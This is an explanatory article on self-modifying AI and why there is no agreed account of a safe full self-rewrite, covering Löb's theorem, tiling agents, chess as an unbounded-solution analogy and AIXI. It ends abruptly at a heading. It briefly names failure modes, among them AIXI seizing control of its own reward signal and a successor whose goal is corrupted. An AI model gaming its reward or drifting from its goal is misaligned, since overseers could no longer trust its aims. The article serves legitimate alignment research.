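# Self-modifying AI: why there is no agreed account, even in principle, of a safe full self-rewrite

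## What a full self-rewrite is, and the logic needed to discuss it

Self-modifying AI is artificial intelligence that can change its own program. Some of these changes are simple. For example, a program might replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. A sorting routine's job is easy to specify (return the same items, in order), so the program can test the new routine against that description. If the new routine still turns out to be faulty, the rest of the program is unchanged and can detect the fault.

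Now suppose that the program also contains a proof checker, and that it accepts a change to its code only when the checker has passed a mathematical proof that the change is an improvement. Eventually, a proposed change would replace the checker itself. The old checker can examine this proposal only once. After the replacement, the new checker checks every later change, including changes to itself, and if it passes bad proofs, no other part of the program can catch them. So the old checker has to verify in advance a general claim about every proof the new one will ever pass, even though most of those proofs do not exist yet.

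Whether an AI could safely make the second kind of change, and on what grounds, is a question that involves both mathematical logic and the theory of AI. A small group of researchers has worked on it since the early 2000s, but they have no agreed answer, even for an imaginary computer with unlimited time and memory.

### Rewrites and successors

*Self-modification* means an AI changing its own program, but the line between a program and its data is blurry. Readers argued about it in 2013 under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a draft paper on the subject. One reader said that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. Yet a calculator stores the digits typed into it, and hardly anybody would call it self-modifying. Another reader explained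 the difference using Turing machines, the simple abstract computers of logic textbooks. A calculator's memory changes, but the table of rules that determines its next step does not. The reply was that a machine with a fixed table can simulate a second machine whose table changes. Whether a system counts as self-modifying therefore depends partly on the level at which one describes it. Nobody in the thread settled the point, but the safety question doesn't require a perfect definition, because it concerns which parts of the system the system itself cannot change.

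In *full self-rewriting*, an AI can replace any part of itself, including its proof checker, the axioms behind it, its goal and its rule for accepting changes. The rewriting is "full" because every part may change, even if little changes at once. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, expect an advanced AI to modify itself regularly but leave most of its architecture intact most of the time.

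A system with a *fixed verifier*, a checking program that approves or rejects rewrites and never changes, does not perform a full self-rewrite, even if it rewrites everything else. Some people think such a design is enough. In the discussion of *AI reflection problem*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter proposed a permanent upper program that searches for proofs and replaces a lower program whenever it proves that a better one exists. The lower program could then modify itself freely. He acknowledged that both programs run on physical hardware, so the lower one, acting in the world, could accidentally damage the upper one. Another commenter asked whether the upper program would then have to reason about what the lower one might do to it, which would bring back the problem of a reasoner that reasons about itself.

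A *successor* is the agent that exists after a rewrite, or a new agent that the first one builds. One word covers both because the decision is the same. Whether a program overwrites its own memory with new code or installs that code on another machine and switches itself off, the decision depends on what the code will do when it runs. A strict rule for self-editing would achieve little alongside a lax rule for building other agents, since the agent could get around the strict rule by building the edited version. The question here is whether the predecessor has good reason to run the successor, which is separate from whether the two are, in some deeper sense, the same individual.

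### Why the discussion turns on proof

Proof may seem an odd standard for an AI that has to act in a messy world. Michael Roy Ames raised this objection early on, in a 2004 reply headed *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. He wrote that people change their minds on less than proof and still function, and that a designer could set the acceptable level of doubt as low as he liked.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky wants something like proof because small doubts add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrecking the system, the chance of getting through a thousand rewrites is about 37 per cent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of that sort every time, but a proof adds no new risk at each step, provided that its axioms are true. He also points out that early rewrites would take place inside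 a computer chip, a far more predictable environment than the outside world. He claims only that something like mathematical reasoning may suit certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development.

### Theories, proofs and the box

A *theory* is a set of axioms (statements that serve as starting points) with rules for deriving further statements. For example, one rule derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A *proof* is a finite list of statements in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the statement proved. Each line can be checked mechanically, so a short program can verify whether a list is a proof, but finding a proof can be far harder.

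The usual example of a theory is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and the next number after any number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. Two of the axioms deal with addition:

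x + 0 = x
x + next(y) = next(x + y)

If we write 1 for next(0) and 2 for next(1), these axioms give 1 + 1 = 1 + next(0) = next(1 + 0) = next(1) = 2. This is a proof in PA that 1 + 1 = 2, with a few pedantic lines left out.

PA has symbols only for numbers and operations on them, but it can also express facts about proofs. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to do this by giving every formula a code number. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2, and these numbers are used as powers of successive primes, then the formula "0 = 0" has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Anyone can recover the formula by factoring 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a code number in a similar way. "The number n codes a proof of X" is then a long but ordinary arithmetical statement about n, and for any particular n, PA can prove or disprove it by calculation.

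So "some number codes a proof of X" is also a statement of arithmetic. Logicians write it as □X and read it as "X is provable". This is a different statement from X, because it is about whether a proof of X exists, even if X itself is about prime numbers.

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if it proves only true statements. To show that a theory is consistent, it is enough to show that it does not prove one particular sentence. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* use "not 0 = 0", written ⊥. Every theory of this kind proves 0 = 0, so one that also proved ⊥ would contradict itself. "PA is consistent" can therefore be written as "not □⊥", which is a statement of arithmetic, so we can ask whether PA proves it.

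PA does not prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This follows from Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem*, which says that no consistent theory proves its own consistency if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that PA is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe it is, and stronger theories prove it.

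A sound theory is always consistent, since ⊥ is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The second incompleteness theorem provides an example. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, then the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is false. Yet PA cannot refute this axiom, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, so adding the axiom to PA produces a consistent theory. A successor that reasoned in this theory would never contradict itself, but it would wrongly conclude that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually succeeds. A predecessor therefore needs assurance that the successor's conclusions are true, which a proof of consistency does not provide.

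### Accepting one proof, and accepting every proof

Let X be Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Suppose an agent that reasons in PA receives a long purported proof of X. If its checker verifies every line, the agent has derived X from its own axioms and can accept it without judging whether PA is trustworthy in general.

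For any particular file, PA proves the statement "if this file is a proof of X, then X". If the file is a proof of X, PA can prove X by repeating the file's lines, and the conditional follows. If it is not, PA can show this by calculation, and the conditional holds because its first half is false.

Without the file, the agent can still consider the statement "if there is a PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture, of any length, then the conjecture is true", written □X → X. Most people would agree at once, because they take the axioms of PA to be true. The agent cannot prove it by checking files, since it covers infinitely many possible files and the agent has seen none of them. The agent needs a general argument, from its own axioms, that whatever PA proves is true.

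The *soundness schema* is the family of statements "if this theory proves X, then X is true", with one member for each X. When X is ⊥, the statement is □⊥ → ⊥. PA proves that ⊥ is false, so within PA this is equivalent to "not □⊥", which says that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove this. Löb's theorem, a later result, shows more generally that PA proves the statement for a given X only if it proves X itself.

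An agent deciding whether to hand over to a successor has no particular proof to check. As a commenter on *AI reflection problem* put it, the original AI can confirm any single proof its modified self produces, but to have a reason to modify itself, it must know that every possible proof of that kind is good.

### Where the question came from

Yudkowsky (2004) raised the problem in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, an October post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology. His test case was the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite would be beneficial. He argued that before such a machine could switch to a new proof verifier, it would have to prove the soundness schema for that verifier: if the verifier accepts P, then P.

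Two other participants, Ben Goertzel and Wei Dai, thought this requirement was too strong. In Dai's version, the machine only has to prove that the new verifier accepts the same theorems as the old one and does so faster. Yudkowsky answered that a faster copy is an improvement only if the original was doing something worthwhile. He imagined a machine whose starting program repeatedly presses a button that gives a painful electric shock, so a copy that ran twice as fast would give twice as many shocks. The machine therefore has to assume somewhere that its present system works, and it is difficult to include that assumption without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

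Yudkowsky sketched a repair that adds a separate test for a new verifier, which may accept only what the old one would have accepted. But then some parts of the machine must stay hardcoded, and the machine no longer rewrites all of itself by a single criterion. He also found the repair too restrictive, because he had in mind an AI that could weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, a stricter school that does not assume that every statement is either true or false. When Dai suggested that well-chosen axioms would solve the problem, Yudkowsky asked which axioms, and said that he knew of no formal system for proving how much expected benefit a self-rewriting prover brings.

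The problem reached a wider audience through his talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, which *Official Videos from the Singularity Summit* lists as "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence". *So You Want to Save the World*, a catalogue of research problems, describes the problem as how an agent that is considering radically changing how it makes decisions can make sure the change will not leave it worse off by its own standards.

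*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, put this problem into mathematical form. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. According to its abstract, the draft presents technical ways around the logical obstacle, but these only partly address the underlying puzzles, and the case of agents that reason with probabilities remains open.

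### What is missing

Self-modifying software already exists. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to get better at programming tasks, and that has given itself improved editing tools and a record of which earlier changes failed. The logical difficulty does not show that a very capable AI or a safe full rewrite is impossible. Gödel's theorem rules out one direct way of using a theory to justify trust in that same theory, but there may be other ways.

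Researchers have no agreed, complete specification of an agent that can rewrite every part of itself, keep its goal through all the rewrites, and keep good reasons for trusting its own mathematics. Candidates and partial results exist, but researchers differ even over which approach to pursue. One participant in the discussion *Seeking Collaborators* has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem and prefers to work with probabilities. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that one generally cannot show that a desirable property persists from agent to successor by studying that property alone, so one has to analyse a whole design. The agent's program need not be fast, and would count even if it needed a computer larger than the universe, as the obvious program for perfect chess does.

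## Solving a problem in principle and in practice: the case of chess

The obvious program for perfect chess examines every possible move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play has ended. It then picks a move that leads to the best result it can force. A competent programmer could write this program in a day, but no computer that could exist would finish calculating the first move.

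Such a program is an *unbounded solution*, meaning a fully specified program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. Full specification is the demanding requirement, because somebody must have written down every step, leaving only time and memory lacking. A problem is *solved in principle* once somebody has an unbounded solution to it. A *bounded solution* is a program that solves the problem well enough on a computer that can exist.

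Written records document each stage in solving chess. At first there was no solution, then there was one that needed unlimited computing power, and later there was a good one that worked with limited computing power.

### Poe's argument against chess-playing machines

In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel toured the United States with the Turk, a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess by clockwork. The writer Edgar Allan Poe watched it in Richmond, Virginia, and in April 1836 he correctly argued in the Southern Literary Messenger that it concealed a human player. Part of his case came from observation. For example, the Turk made its moves at irregular intervals, and its shoulder moved about two seconds before its arm did. Poe also thought he could show by reasoning alone that no machine could be playing.

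In this part of the essay, reprinted on the website History of Information, Poe compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's machine for computing mathematical tables. He writes that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so we can imagine gears that pass through the steps in order. He argues that chess is different because no particular move follows necessarily from the position, and different spectators would recommend different moves. Even if the machine's own moves were somehow fixed, he adds, its opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them.

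Poe was right that the rules of chess do not determine the next move, but a machine can still have a fixed way of choosing one. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes a strategy that numbers the legal moves in a standard order and always plays the first. The strategy is terrible, but the position determines each move as strictly as the figures in a sum determine its answer. The machine doesn't have to predict what the opponent will freely choose, because its rule gives a reply to any move he might make. Babbage later designed a machine, the Analytical Engine, that could use the result of one operation to determine the next.

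Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a true machine because it sometimes lost. He claimed that anyone who had found the principle for playing chess by machine could extend it to win every game. Shannon called this a non sequitur, and he was right about real machines, because a machine with limited time will make mistakes. Poe's claim is nearly correct for the unbounded program. The procedure that finds a forced win in one position finds one in every position that has one, although no procedure can force a win where none exists.

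### The program for perfect chess

An exhaustive search needs a definition of what it is searching for. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave one in 1913, in a paper that later writers often misreported. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) went back to the original in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*. Zermelo wanted to define a "winning position" mathematically, without reference to the players' skill. A position is winning for White if White has a way of playing that wins whatever Black does. If not, White may still be able to avoid defeat forever, which counts as a draw. If White cannot do that either, Black can force a win. Every position is therefore exactly one of a win for White, a draw, or a win for Black.

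Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win takes. He argued that a forced win never needs more moves than the game has positions. He reasoned that in a longer win some position would occur twice, and White could have saved time by playing the first time the move he played the second time. Dénes König found a gap in this argument. Zermelo had assumed that Black would also play the same way both times. Zermelo then gave a new proof, and László Kalmár later showed that the original idea could be made rigorous.

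According to Schwalbe and Walker, Zermelo did not solve chess by working backward from the end of the game, though textbooks often credit him with doing so. He did not even assume that games end, and the first proof by working backward seems to date from 1944.

Working backward is, however, the method of Shannon's perfect player. Score a win for White as +1, a draw as 0 and a win for Black as −1. The value of any position then comes from three instructions:

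1. If the game is over, the value is the result.
2. Otherwise, list every legal move and use these same instructions to find the value of the position it leads to.
3. If it is White's turn, take the highest of those values. If it is Black's turn, take the lowest.

A machine playing White makes a move with the highest value. That value is the result White gets if Black replies as well as possible, so White does at least as well if Black blunders.

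We can carry out the whole procedure by hand on a very small game. Put four matches on a table. Two players take turns, each removing one or two matches, and whoever takes the last match wins. Only five games are possible:

| Matches taken, turn by turn | Winner |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | second player |
| 1, 1, 2 | first player |
| 1, 2, 1 | first player |
| 2, 1, 1 | first player |
| 2, 2 | second player |

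Suppose the first player starts by taking one match, which leaves three. If the second player takes one, two remain, and the first player takes both and wins. If the second player takes two, the first player takes the last match and wins. So taking one match has the value +1 for the first player. If the first player starts by taking two, the second player can take the remaining two and win, so this opening has the value −1. The first player wins one of the two games that begin this way, but only because the second player makes a mistake, so the first player should start by taking one match.

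The same calculation for larger piles shows that the player to move loses, against good play, exactly when the number of matches is a multiple of three. Anyone who knows this can play perfectly without search, even with a million matches. Shannon points out that Nim, a related game with several piles, has a formula of this kind, and that engineers had already built a machine that used it to play perfectly. Nobody has found such a formula for chess, and he thought that probably nobody would, because the rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

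### Why the search ends, and how long it would take

The three instructions give an answer only if every line of play eventually stops, so the draw rules matter. Under Article 9 of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) laws, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If nobody claims a draw, play continues until the game ends automatically, which happens when the same position has occurred five times or when each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move (unless the last of these moves is checkmate).

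Labelle's *The longest possible chess game* explains that FIDE introduced the automatic draw rules only in 2014. Before then, two players who never claimed a draw could have played forever. Shannon avoided this problem by treating the 50-move rule as if it always ended the game.

The 75-move rule alone makes chess finite. Pawns cannot move backward, and each of the 16 pawns can move at most six times, which makes 96 pawn moves. The players can capture at most 30 pieces, since the kings stay on the board. So at most 126 moves in any game can restart the count to 75. Some pawn moves must also be captures, because opposing pawns block each other. After allowing for this and a few other details, Labelle calculates that the longest possible game lasts 8,848.5 moves, counting a turn by each player as one move.

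To estimate the size of the search, Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position. A move by White and a reply by Black then give 30 × 30, or roughly a thousand, possibilities. A typical game of 40 moves by each side therefore has about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. A machine that examined a million of them every second would need about 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. Shannon's paper says "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is correct but far below the calculated figure. He also considered a dictionary that listed the right move for every position, which would need about 10⁴³ entries.

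### From the perfect program to Deep Blue

Shannon wanted a machine that could play a reasonably good game, so he kept the search but limited it to a few moves ahead. Since the game is not over at that point, the machine estimates who is winning. Shannon's illustrative formula counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5, a queen as 9 and the king as 200. The machine adds up White's points and subtracts Black's. If White is a rook ahead but two pawns behind, the position scores 5 − 2 = 3 in White's favour.

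Smaller terms subtract points for badly placed pawns and add points for many available moves. The king's value of 200 exceeds everything else combined, so the machine will give up any other piece to save the king.

The machine then takes the highest and lowest values as before. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best reply, the three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

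Cutting the search short creates problems that the perfect program doesn't have. If the machine stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the formula shows White a queen ahead, although Black is about to take White's queen. Shannon therefore wanted the machine to apply the formula only when no exchange was in progress. He also wanted it to skip pointless moves, since examining every line three moves deep would take more than 16 minutes per move, even at a million positions a second.

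Later programmers found a way, now called alpha-beta pruning, to skip moves without losing accuracy. In Shannon's example, suppose the machine has already calculated that White's first move is worth +1. It then finds a reply to the second move that brings the value down to −7. It can skip Black's other replies, because the second move can be worth no more than −7 and the first is worth +1.

In 1996 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2. It won the opening game, which IBM's *Deep Blue* describes as the first win by a computer against a reigning champion at normal speed. Deep Blue won the rematch, in New York in May 1997, by 3½–2½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. The world title was not at stake. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, recalls that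 the team had doubled the computer's size and speed and added much more knowledge of what makes a position good or bad. The rematch took place 47 years after Shannon published the unbounded solution.

Deep Blue did not solve chess, and nobody has proved whether the starting position is a win for White or a draw. Programmers have worked backward from checkmate to produce tables of perfect play for every ending with seven or fewer pieces, including kings, except the rare ones where a player may still castle. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly from the start. Their solution does not cover every position that players could reach by playing badly.

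### Testing an idea by trying to write the program

Imagine a philosopher of chess, some time before Shannon, who says that a machine should always play the move with the greatest *ideal goodness*. He writes G(m) for the ideal goodness of a move m and proves several theorems about G. A programmer trying to implement this theory can write the code that displays the board, reads the opponent's moves and lists the legal replies. She can't write the code that computes G, because the theory doesn't explain how to compute it, so she uses a random number as a placeholder.

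Her program now plays legal chess. Shannon played a few games against a random player of this sort and usually won in four or five moves. A faster computer would not improve the program, because the theory includes no method for calculating G.

A useful test of any proposed solution is whether you could write the program if you had unlimited computing power. You could for perfect chess, because the three instructions completely define Shannon's value of a position, even though it may look as abstract as G. The philosopher's theory fails this test, and you can discover that with a pencil, well before writing any code for the display.

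The test allows any amount of computation but no unexplained helper. A program that gets the best move from an oracle fails the test, because it only renames G.

### Does the unbounded solution have to come first?

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky uses chess to defend studying imaginary agents with unlimited computing power. He argues that someone who could not say how to play perfect chess even on an infinite computer would have no hope of building a practical chess machine, and that the same may be true of self-modifying AI. The argument depends on several premises, some more secure than others.

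The argument is that a program that works on a small computer also works on an enormous one, so if we cannot write a program that solves a problem on the enormous computer, we cannot write one that solves it on the small computer either. This is sound as long as "solves" means the same thing in both cases. But a bounded solution only has to work well enough, and a chess program that plays decently on a laptop may not play perfectly on any machine. Someone could therefore have a bounded solution without an unbounded one.

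The next premise is that if unlimited computing power would not help us, we must be confused about the task itself. Poe, for example, lacked the idea that a fixed procedure could deal with an opponent's free choices, and faster gears would not have helped him.

Yudkowsky then claims that somebody this confused could not possibly build a practical machine, but history gives reasons to doubt this. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Even in chess, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a machine by 1914 that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. He needed only explicit rules for that ending, not a general theory of search.

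A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that these inventors could recognize success and recover from failure. Newcomen could see whether his engine was raising water, and he could mend it if it broke. An AI that installs a faulty proof checker may have destroyed the part that would have detected the fault. That is a good reason to understand a full self-rewrite before attempting one, but it doesn't show that the understanding must take the form of an unbounded program.

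A harder objection is that modern chess engines learned much of what they do, so a bounded solution can rely on a part that its designers could not have specified. Shannon had already sketched a higher-level program that would adjust the numbers in the evaluation formula according to which games the machine won. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero took a similar idea much further. It started with only the rules, trained a neural network to judge positions by playing millions of games against itself, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines. Nobody could have written the network's judgement of positions by hand or fully understands it now.

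AlphaZero still searched ahead, and it learned from the results of finished games, which the rules of chess define exactly. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network that plays strongly without searching ahead, but it learned from evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching. Learning changed how these programs estimate who is winning, but the rules still defined what counts as a win. A full self-rewrite lacks such a definition, among other things. A training score would have to show whether the agent's goal and its grounds for trusting mathematics will survive all its later rewrites, including those that happen after training ends.

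Unbounded models can also mislead. Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect. They look at the board, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. For such players, the slightest winning advantage is as good as checkmate next move, and all drawing moves are equally good. A designer who copied this attitude would overlook the skill of setting problems for a fallible opponent, which matters a great deal in practical chess. Nobody can run an unbounded program, so its design may also contain errors that a test run would expose.

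Some of the difficulties of self-modification may likewise come from the idealised setting. Yudkowsky admits in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the formal logic he uses is a poor fit for most of the world outside a computer chip. He also says that nobody can be certain the comparison with chess holds, but that research has to start somewhere.

One commenter thought that this was too weak a reason. He wrote that one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. There were perhaps ten billion equally plausible models, he argued, so research on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. He suggested waiting until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that he would be interested in a paper on an economy that builds another economy while keeping the prices of basic goods fixed.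 He argued that a definite model lets researchers say exactly what it fails to do. He would count a list of five important properties missing from his own model as a success.

This reply explains how researchers can learn from an unrealistic model, but it does not show that the lessons will apply to the AI people eventually build. The chess argument still supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's "entirely hopeless". If we cannot write the program for any computer, we probably misunderstand part of the problem, and looking for the program is one way to find out which part.

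### AIXI: an agent behind a wall

The same test applies to agents in general. Unlike a chess program, which starts with the rules and a definition of winning, an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to work out the rules as it acts. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter specified such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of steps.

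AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program that turns actions into observations and rewards. It considers every possible program and discards those whose outputs don't match the observations and rewards so far. Each remaining program of L bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more.

Suppose, unrealistically, that only two programs remain, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. With one step left, action A earns a reward of 1 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, for an average of 0.8. Action B earns nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one, for an average of 0.6, so AIXI takes action A.

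When more steps remain, AIXI works backward much as Shannon's program does:

value(history) = the highest, over all actions, of the average of [next reward + value(longer history)]

Shannon's program takes the lowest value when the opponent moves. AIXI instead averages over what the environment might do, weighted by the probabilities of the remaining programs.

AIXI needs more than a very large computer, because it must consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. If "unlimited computing power" includes a machine that can complete infinitely many steps, AIXI passes the test, since its definition leaves nothing unspecified. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that it can still behave very badly, given an unlucky choice of the programming language used to measure the lengths of programs.

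AIXI passes only because it is separate from its environment. It sends out actions and receives observations and rewards, and the two interact in no other way. Suppose one available action drops an anvil on the computer that runs AIXI. AIXI can learn that anvils crush things, but its formula assumes that another observation and another choice will follow every action, so it does not represent the possibility that the computation will stop.

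Self-modification exposes the same gap. Suppose one action replaces AIXI's code with a program that always presses the leftmost button. AIXI values this action using its formula for the next step, which again takes the highest value over all actions. It therefore assumes that it will keep choosing the best action after its original code is gone. Some environment programs might happen to imitate the effects of the damage, but the formula doesn't connect those effects with a change to AIXI itself.

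There is no agreed way to remove the wall between the agent and its environment while keeping the agent fully specified. One could add a term to the formula for "the expected value of all effects on the agent's own program", but without a method for calculating it, the term is as empty as the ideal goodness of a chess move. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky still regards AIXI as progress because it let him state his objections precisely. Besides the anvil problem, he objects that AIXI might seize control of its own reward signal, and that it can pursue only goals about what it senses, not goals about the world.

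### Why exact simulation does not help

It seems that an agent with unlimited computing power could easily judge a proposed successor by simulating it. The agent would run an exact copy of the successor in an exact copy of the world, watch everything that happens, and hand over control only if it liked the outcome. If we grant the agent a perfect model of the world, this looks like a complete specification.

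To simulate its successor exactly, the agent needs enough memory to hold all of the successor's memory, plus some extra to run the simulation and judge the result. If the agent has 1,000 units of memory and the extra work takes 10, the successor can have at most 990. The next successor can have at most 980, and after a hundred rewrites no memory is left. Even if the agent was trying to become more capable, it could approve only successors with less memory than itself.

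Infinite memory would remove this limit, but the first agent might still never reach a decision. Suppose the successor also judges its own successors by exact simulation. The first agent then has to simulate the successor simulating the next agent, which is simulating the one after that. Unless the chain of rewrites stops somewhere, the calculation never finishes.

An agent that could simulate its successor exactly would also lose the usual reason for building it. Shannon observed that the designer of a chess program could, in principle, work out every move it would make and so play just as well himself. In practice this would take far too long, and given equal time to think, the machine might well beat him. The designer could still expect it to play well because he knew how it chose its moves, even without knowing which moves it would choose. An account of safe self-rewriting has to give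 an agent similar grounds for approving a successor without predicting its exact actions, a requirement known as the Vingean principle.

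## What a safe full rewrite would have to achieve

The more often an agent expects to rewrite itself, the stronger its grounds for approving each successor must be. An agent might reasonably accept a small chance of disaster if it meant to rewrite itself only once, but one that expects to do so a thousand or a billion times faces that chance at every rewrite.

### How small risks add up

If each rewrite has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the agent, however well the earlier rewrites went, the chance that at least one of a thousand rewrites ruins it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After ten thousand rewrites, the chance that it is still intact is about 1 in 22,000.

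To keep the total risk over a billion rewrites below 1 per cent, the risk of each would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing can hardly establish a risk that low. By a statistical rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Three thousand such trials would therefore show a rate below 0.1 per cent, but showing a rate below one in a hundred billion would take 300 billion for every rewrite.

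Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, simulated a mild version of this problem. Their program repeatedly adjusted how finely it divided a curve when estimating the area under it. One version adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks. At one of the two accuracy levels they tried, it had adopted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs, each only 40 rounds long. (Some of those changes made no difference, so the figure overstates the harm.)

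The 63 per cent figure depends on the risks being independent. If a thousand rewrites all go through the same checker, and the only danger is a 0.1 per cent chance that this checker is faulty, then the total risk is 0.1 per cent. The risk might also shrink as the agent improves. If it is 1 per cent at the first rewrite, 0.1 per cent at the second, 0.01 per cent at the third and so on, the total never reaches 1.2 per cent. Later versions might also repair earlier mistakes, though a version with a corrupted goal would not regard that goal as a mistake. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* therefore asks only that no significant part of the risk arise anew at each rewrite.

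Wu and colleagues show that statistics can sometimes meet this demand. Their system starts with a limit on the total chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement, say 5 per cent. It then allows test number k an error chance of at most 5 per cent divided by k(k + 1), which is 2.5 per cent for the first test, about 0.8 per cent for the second and about 0.4 per cent for the third. These amounts never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests there are. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are related, so the tests don't have to be independent for the guarantee to hold.

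Later tests are stricter and need more evidence, but the amount needed grows slowly. Suppose a change raises the average score by one percentage point, and we want a 90 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 236,000 paired comparisons are enough on the first test, and about 631,000 on the thousandth.

So the arithmetic of repeated risk does not by itself make proof necessary. Yudkowsky also wants proof because some rewrites affect how the agent represents or interprets its goal. A new version could pass a test showing that its average score on a declared set of tasks has gone up, yet still misread its goal in a situation the tasks never included. Wu and colleagues also keep the program that scores the changes outside the part the system may rewrite, so their guarantee does not cover a full self-rewrite.

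Proof is attractive because its reliability doesn't decrease with length. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reproduces a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky writes that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He considers this the important property of a proof, rather than certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent for all we know.

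A proof can still fail to guarantee safety if one of its axioms is false or if it proves the wrong statement. If an axiom has a 1 per cent chance of being false, a billion rewrites that rely on it may all share that 1 per cent risk without adding to it, but they may all fail together if the axiom is false. As an example of proving the wrong statement, MIRI cites Michael Rabin's 1979 proof that nobody could decrypt messages in his encryption system without being able to factor a certain large number. The proof did not cover attackers who could trick the user into decrypting a message of their choosing, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that such attackers would find the system much easier to break.

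MIRI says on the same page that an AI proved correct might work, while one not proved correct definitely won't. The first claim is fair, but the second is stronger than the arithmetic above supports.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft turns this standard into a simple model. A *proof-based agent* acts only when it has proved that the action achieves its goal. Write G for the statement that the goal is achieved. The agent's rule is then:

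do action b only after finding a proof, in theory T, of "if I do b, then G"

In the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that no real agent is likely to behave this way all the time, but they argue that formal proof is the best available model of abstract reasoning and that lessons from it may apply to more realistic agents.

A small game adapted from the 2013 draft illustrates the rule. An agent controls two empty memory registers and may write one whole number into each. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, it scores 20 points. If it leaves the registers empty, it scores 0. If it writes anything else, it loses 1,000 points.

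Let G be "the score does not fall below zero", and let T be Peano arithmetic (PA). The whole game can run inside a computer, so PA can express its rules as statements about numbers. The agent looks for a pair it can prove acceptable. It finds that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, derives "if I write 2 and 6, then G", and writes those two numbers. It has no such proof for 3 and 5, which add to 8 but multiply to 15. If it never finds a proof for any pair, it leaves the registers empty and G still holds.

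This goal is deliberately modest. The agent doesn't have to earn the 20 points, so showing that it is safe doesn't require showing that its search will succeed.

### Approving a successor from its code

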